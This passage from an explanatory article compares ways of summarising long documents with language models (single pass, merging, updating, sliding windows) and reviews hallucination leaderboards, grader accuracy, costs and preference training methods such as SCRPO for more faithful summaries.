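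Suppose the loss is aT² for a single pass over T words and bT for chunks. Chunking then loses less once T exceeds b/a. A model with half the value of a doubles that length, so a correct result from 2024 can still be a poor guide to which documents need splitting today. In the paper's experiments, most models got worse at finding a stored value once the input exceeded tens of thousands of tokens, and weaker models working in chunks often beat GPT-4o in a single pass. The exceptions are tasks that depend heavily on links between chunks, such as inferring characters from dialogue.

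Two studies of newer models tested single passes over much longer texts, though neither compared this approach with merging. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, five times from the full text and five times from memory, given only the title and author. The same two models then judged which summary was more complete in each of the 25 pairings per book. A score of −25 means that the summary from the full text won every time, and +25 means that the summary from memory did.

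Reading the book worked better on average than relying on memory for both models, and many books scored below −20. Memory worked better for a few books. *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at close to half a million words, scored above +20 with some combinations of model and judge. Memory also worked better for *Ulysses* in most cases. With Gemini, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between +19 and +25, partly because some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete.

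This result is odd, since the model was given the entire book. Fu and colleagues suggest that working from memory avoids the problem of getting lost in the middle of a very long text. But summaries written from memory have an unfair advantage, since the training data must include many human-written summaries of these books. The judges also looked only for completeness, so a summary could win by including events that aren't in the book. The experiment is evidence that a summary made from one reading can leave out a lot, but it didn't measure how often summaries make false statements.

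Dou and colleagues had 12 models summarise 100 court cases, 20 at each of five lengths from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Another model compared each summary with one by a legal expert, using the 26-item checklist. GPT-4.1's score fell from 57.9 for the shortest cases to 47.3 for the longest, although its context window holds a million tokens. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, fell by about 10 percent. GPT-5's score rose from 52.6 to 55.4, but it started lower than GPT-4.1's, and GPT-5's window was too small for the longest cases, so the program cut off the ends of some documents.

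The longer cases were different cases with more parties and rulings to report, so some of the decline may not be due to how models handle length. Dou and colleagues also conclude that models omit more than they hallucinate, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 66.6 percent and its recall 55.3 percent. Recall does measure omission, but as in PRISMA, precision also falls when a summary includes a true fact that the expert left out.

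None of these studies used a model from late 2026, and none had people check both single-pass and merged summaries by the same model of whole books. It seems likely that current models summarise a novel more faithfully in one pass than in several, but these studies leave that uncertain.

### How often recent models add unsupported content

Two public leaderboards measure faithfulness on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words. That is twice the length of the council's report on roads and bridges, but much shorter than a novel.

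Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, launched a harder version of its hallucination leaderboard in late 2025. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles it declines to summarise.

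At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Better reasoning doesn't guarantee a better result on this test.

Vectara also found that rates were generally higher for longer articles, perhaps partly because longer articles get longer summaries. The prompt allows a summary of up to 20 percent of the article's length, which is about 5 sentences for a 500-word article and 100 sentences for a 10,000-word one. If each sentence had a 0.2 percent chance of making the summary fail, the rate would be 1 percent for the short article and 18 percent for the long one, even if the model read both equally well.

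There is also some doubt about the grader. Vectara's own researchers developed another method, FaithJudge, because of the limits of existing detectors, as they explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It gives a language model several summaries in which people have marked the hallucinations, all of the same article, then has it judge a new summary of that article. FaithJudge agrees with people much better than trained detectors such as HHEM do on a set of difficult summaries, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). But it needs human labels for every article, which would be expensive for 7,700 articles.

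*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the other leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, with new judges. The tasks include summarising, answering questions and rewriting, always from a supplied document. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response properly addresses the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge every response, and the score is the average of their verdicts.

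| Model | Accurate responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |

By March 2026 the best score was 76.2 percent, by GPT-5.2, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

We can't conclude that a quarter of the best model's responses contain a hallucination. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had rated. The judges' published precision and recall imply that people accepted 252 of these and rejected 68.

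| | Accepted by the judge | Rejected responses that the judge caught | Accepted responses that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 245 of 320 | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 205 of 320 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

More than half of each judge's rejections were false alarms. People would have given these responses a score of 79 percent, and the two judges an average of 70. A model that scores about 70 on the leaderboard may therefore be noticeably better than its score. The ranking is also uncertain, because the top four models come from the two companies that made the judges, and models tend to favour their own output. That bias can't explain everything, though, since GPT-5.1 scored low.

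The only figures for whole books are older. Deng and colleagues tested models on recent novels and report faithfulness scores for summary sentences between 0.15 and 0.67, with GPT-4o scoring highest. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's much higher result in *FABLES*, because readers there judged single claims, and a whole sentence is more likely to contain an error. Sentences unrelated to any key fact scored especially low, so padding a book summary seems risky.

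These numbers show that recent models still add unsupported content to a noticeable share of single-pass responses, even at moderate lengths. The two leaderboards gave every model just one attempt, so they don't measure whether more passes would help.

### What one reading sees and what pieces make easier

The best argument for a single pass is that the model has the whole document in context, so it can connect the engineer's assurance that Harle Bridge was safe with the later news that nobody had inspected the piers. This advantage should grow as models get better at relating distant passages, because they can only do so when both passages are in context.

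The best argument for working in chunks is that the model has to address every part of the document. A chunk from the middle gets its own summary, even if the model would have omitted it when summarizing all 60,000 words at once. This probably helps explain why a checklist filled in chunk by chunk captured so many more facts about court cases than leading models' summaries did.

Summarising in pieces also makes checking easier. *GenerationPrograms* recommends summarising each source document separately because this filters out irrelevant text and preserves the link between a statement and its document. The paper assumes that recent methods reliably produce faithful summaries of single documents, which is too optimistic given the leaderboard results. But the link still helps when a summary is wrong, because a checker knows which document to look in.

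A program can get some of both advantages by drafting in one pass and then checking the draft against pieces of the source. The appeal of this approach depends partly on the cost of the extra reading.

### The cost of summarising 60,000 words

A report five times as long as the council's would have 60,000 words, or about 80,000 tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. That would fill 8 percent of a million-token context window. The calculation below assumes a 1,000-word final summary and ignores the short instructions in each call.

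- **Single pass:** The model reads the report once and writes the summary.
- **Merging:** The program cuts the report into ten chunks of 6,000 words. The model writes 500 words about each, then merges the ten local summaries in one more call.
- **Updating:** The model goes through the same ten chunks, rewriting a 1,000-word running summary each time.
- **Sliding windows:** With SliSum's settings for scientific papers (750-word windows, 150-word steps and K = 5), the program makes 416 calls, including the repeats at both ends. Each produces about 50 words. If 50 statements survive the filter, 50 short calls sort their clusters and one joins the results.
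- **Five full drafts:** The model summarises the whole report five times, and a sixth call combines the drafts.

Companies usually charge more for words a model writes than for words it reads. The last column assumes that a written word costs five times as much.

| Method | Calls | Words read | Words written | Calls that must run in sequence | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 |
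| Merging | 11 | 65,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Updating | 10 | 69,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Sliding windows | 467 | 318,000 | 22,000 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Five full drafts | 6 | 305,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 5.2 |

With merging and updating, the model reads little more than it does in a single pass, and most of the extra cost comes from writing. Sliding windows and full drafts cost several times as much because the model reads everything about five times. A discount for repeated input would make the five drafts cheaper, since they all begin with the same text, but it would save much less on sliding windows, which each begin at a different place. Models that reason at length before answering write more in every call, which could make 467 calls far more expensive than the table shows.

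Waiting time depends on which calls can run at once. The calls for the ten chunk summaries can, as can those for the 416 windows or the five drafts. Updating can't run in parallel because each call needs the summary from the one before. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which is about combining search results, makes the same comparison for merging. Reducing N texts to M by merging one pair at a time takes N − M consecutive steps, and a text merged early may go through all of them. Merging many pairs at once roughly halves the number of texts in each round, so it takes about log₂(N/M) rounds. Merging ten texts into one takes four rounds this way, instead of nine steps.

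Checking can easily require processing more text than any of the methods in the table. If the final summary has 50 claims and a checker reads the whole 60,000-word report for each one, it reads three million words. If the program has recorded which 6,000-word chunk each claim came from, the checker reads 300,000. A single call could check all 50 claims while reading the report only once, but the checker would have to find the evidence for every claim itself.

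A single pass can skip details, especially minor ones from the middle of the document, while merging tends to lose the links between chunks, such as the reason for an event or the identity of a person. *CourtPressGER* (2025), a paper on turning German court rulings into press releases, describes updating as better at preserving detail but more likely to produce incoherent text, which fits what Chang and colleagues' proofreaders reported.

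Updating also has trouble with early details. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra. In long programming sessions, each time the model summarizes its earlier work, it can lose details such as why a fix failed. OpenAI therefore lets Astra keep separate notes and search the earlier text, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary.

Sliding windows are the most likely to lose a rare but important fact, because SliSum's filter removes anything that too few local summaries mention. Five full drafts are better at keeping such facts if the program accepts a fact from any one of them, but it then accepts mistakes the same way. A reader who mainly fears missing something might do better to spend the money for four extra drafts on a checklist.

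### Training the improvement into the model

Methods that use several passes must repeat them for every document. The alternative is to run the extra passes only during training, then use the improved model in a single pass. *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization* (Hu, Koppula and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method of this kind called SCRPO. The model learns from its own corrections, without human labels or a stronger model.

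For each training document, SCRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes several summaries.
2. It splits each summary into atomic facts and decides whether the document supports each one. The hallucination score is the share of facts that it finds unsupported.
3. If any fact is unsupported, the model receives a list of the faulty facts and corrects the summary with as few changes as possible.
4. The program pairs a good example with a bad one. The good one is the *corrected* version of the faulty summary with the lowest hallucination score. The bad one is the uncorrected summary with the highest score.

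Suppose one draft reads "Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in eleven piers", and another reads "Harle Bridge closed in March after a barge cracked eleven piers". The first has one unsupported fact out of three, and the second has two. The program would pair the first draft, corrected to say "two piers", against the unchanged second draft.

Training then uses a form of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which raises the probability of the good example relative to the bad one. Let π be the original model, π′ the model in training, g the good summary and b the bad one. For each pair, training tries to maximise

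log σ(β × [log(π′(g)/π(g)) − log(π′(b)/π(b))]) + α × log π′(g)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets grows when the new model makes the good summary more likely than before and the bad one less likely. The first part could also improve if both summaries became less likely and the bad one fell further, so the last term keeps the good summary's probability high. α and β set the strength of each part.

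Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 documents from each of three collections. XSum and CNN/DM contain news, and SAMSum contains everyday chats. The table shows MiniCheck scores multiplied by 100. "Correction at use" means that the untrained model criticises and corrects each new summary. "Critique only" means training on pairs of uncorrected drafts.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DM | SAMSum |
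|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 71.5 | 43.7 |
| Correction at use | 72.2 | 74.6 | 47.0 |
| Training, critique only | 73.8 | 75.2 | 48.7 |
| SCRPO | 76.1 | 80.6 | 52.3 |

Surprisingly, the trained model beat the procedure it learned from. Hu and colleagues think this is because training combines what the model knows about faithfulness across thousands of documents, whereas correcting summaries during use deals with each document separately. In one of their examples, a Mexican politician claims to have 17 of the 18 *votes needed* for a majority. The original model wrote that he had support from "17 out of 18 member states", although the organisation has 34. The mistake remained after the original model criticised its summary and tried to correct it, but the trained model reported the claim correctly.

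People also compared summaries of 80 XSum articles. They found SCRPO's more faithful in 24 percent of cases and the original model's in 1 percent, with 75 percent ties. The instructions counted two summaries as tied if both had any error, so a tie doesn't mean that both were faithful. For general quality the two models were nearly even, at 31 and 28 percent. The improvement in faithfulness therefore seems real, with no obvious loss of general quality.

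The method might fail on kinds of text that differ from the training data, or with small models. Training on one collection of news improved summaries of the other, but models trained on XSum scored only 47.1 on the chats, about the same as with correction at use. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters became less faithful after training, probably because they were poor at critiquing their own summaries.

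*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) avoids the need for a good critic by inserting errors into good summaries to make the bad examples. This approach raised the faithfulness score of a model with half a billion parameters from 0.72 to 0.77, and that of one with 1.5 billion from 0.81 to 0.86. The seven-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, and ordinary training on the good summaries did just as well at that size.

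A model trained on a grader's judgments can also learn the grader's mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds its preference pairs from several flawed metrics instead of one. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses hallucination detectors to guide corrections of medical summaries, then trains on the results. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collects model feedback on completeness and conciseness as well as faithfulness. That seems wise, since a model trained only to avoid errors could learn to leave things out.

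Voting can also be used in training. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) trains a model to write, in one attempt, text that agrees with its other attempts. For a Llama model on XSum, selecting the draft with the most agreement left a ROUGE score unchanged at 0.361, but training raised it to 0.419. For Mistral, selection and training gave almost the same small gain. ROUGE doesn't measure whether these summaries were more faithful, and training on agreement could easily reinforce a mistake that most drafts share.

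This is much less certain for long documents. SCRPO's summaries were one sentence long, and its sources were short articles and chats. Checking each claim in a 50-claim draft against the full text of a 60,000-word report would again mean reading three million words, and training would repeat this for every draft of every document. The model would also have to judge its own claims about a long text, which even good checkers do badly. If it wrongly accepted "Councillor Marsh", it would not send the error to the correction step.
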